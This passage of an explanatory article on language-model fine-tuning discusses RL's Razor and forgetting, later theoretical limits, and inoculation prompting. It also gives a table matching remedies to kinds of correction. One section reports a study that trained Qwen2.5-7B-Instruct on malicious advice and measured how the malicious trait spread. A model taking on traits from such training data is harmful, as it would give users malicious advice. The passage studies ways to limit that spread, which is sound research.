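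Their explanation, which they call RL's Razor, is that many different sets of answers can earn full reward, and on-policy training tends towards the set closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.04 for the weka and "It cannot fly" 0.01, with the remaining 0.95 on wrong answers. If training keeps only correct samples, it keeps them in their old ratio, so the target is 0.8 and 0.2. For any distribution *q* over correct answers,

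KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q*) − ln P(correct)

where *p* is the starting model and *q\** is this target. The second term is fixed, so the divergence is smallest when *q* equals *q\**. Here it is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Supervised training on "It cannot fly" alone would lead to a divergence of 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that on-policy training with a yes-or-no reward ends at the closest solution.

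They also found that the divergence predicts forgetting. In a small network that learned to tell even from odd digits after learning to recognise clothing, a quadratic function of the divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71 percent. The best predictor was KL(p ‖ q), the divergence from the old model to the new one. The proof concerns the reverse direction, KL(q ‖ p), which explained 93 percent in the small network.

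Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the answers a model trains towards rather than on reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers gave the small network correct labels that were as close as possible to its starting outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Removing the push against wrong answers made little difference as long as the model trained on its own samples.

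A developer can therefore write corrections in wording to which the model already assigns high probability. But when a question has only one accepted answer, all successful methods must reach the same distribution over answers, so on-policy training has no advantage in this respect. On-policy training also can't start unless the model sometimes samples the right answer.

Later work limits the law in other ways. In a simple mathematical model, *Retaining by Doing* finds that supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the starting distribution has one peak, although reinforcement learning is more robust when there are several. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* finds that on-policy updates barely disturb old behaviour that is well separated from the new, and that the disturbance shrinks exponentially with the distance between them.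 This is less reassuring for similar cases, such as flying and flightless rails.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that divergence should be measured on the old task. It proves that the amount of reward a model can lose on an old task is limited by how far its outputs on that task have moved. A small change on the new task doesn't guarantee a small loss on the old one, and the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning covers only new inputs. For example, in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, the model learned all the new facts whether the places had name-like labels or random identifiers, so its outputs on those facts probably changed by similar amounts. But the name-like labels caused about five times as much forgetting.

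Shenfeld and colleagues' measure is practical because nobody can test every earlier ability of a large model. But a developer who wants to preserve one particular correction can and should test it directly.

### Prompts that account for an unwanted trait

Sometimes training data teach something useful together with something harmful. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the harmful trait to each training example, then omits it when the model is in use. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on replies that gave malicious advice. Another model scored the trained model's malice from 0 to 100.

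The score was 91.7 after ordinary training on strongly malicious replies, and 31.6 with instructions drawn at random from a set of three. On milder data, the instructions lowered the score from 34.3 to 2.0. A single fixed instruction worked even better.

This may be because the instruction makes the malicious reply less surprising. If it raises the reply's probability from 0.05 to 0.8, the residual falls from 0.95 to 0.2, so training changes the weights less. Grant and colleagues found that the loss was lower with the instructions. They also found that the gradient pushed the model's internal activity less strongly towards malice. But removing that part of the gradient left the protection intact, so the weaker push can't be the full explanation.

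The instruction does more than act as a label, since random or neutral sentences left 95 to 97 percent of the malice in place. The bird guide's name did confine a correction, but only because texts without the name gave the opposite answer. Grant and colleagues' data had no such opposing examples.

Inoculation also weakens harmless lessons in the same data. When all the malicious replies were in capital letters, 99.4 percent of the model's later text was uppercase after ordinary training, compared with 54.8 percent after training with the three instructions. Inoculation helps stop a trait from spreading, but it is a poor way to remove one. In a model that was already malicious, it changed the score by only 0.7 points compared with ordinary further training.

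### Which remedy serves which correction

The table relates the remedies to the three grades of correction. Several entries are inferences from how a method works, because most of the studies measured forgetting or unwanted spread and did not follow a correction over time. The last column covers the case where the developer uses the remedy during the later training.

| Remedy | Local correction | Rule revision | Lasting correction |
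|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Slower if old examples oppose it | Helps mark where the new rule stops | Yes, if the correction is among the replayed examples |
| Varied restatements | Yes | Yes, if they cover different cases | Not tested |
| Stepping-stone texts | Yes | Less unwanted spread; effect on wanted spread unknown | Not tested |
| Leaving out large gradients | No, may discard the counterexample | No, for the same reason | Yes, for refusals |
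| Gradient projection | Yes | Tends to leave an exception | Yes, if the correction is among the protected examples |
| Ignore-k | Yes | May prevent it | Not tested |
| Weight penalties, low-rank updates | Yes, unless the penalty is strong | No clear help | Weak protection |
| Freezing | No, if it blocks new facts | No, for the same reason | Yes, if later training needs no new facts |
| Self-distillation | Yes, with less certainty | Can preserve the old rule | Yes, the strongest evidence for facts |
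| On-policy training | Only if the model samples the right answer | Possible if the model already knows the class | Often better than supervised training, without a guarantee |
| Inoculation prompts | Can weaken it | Limit unwanted spread | Not tested |
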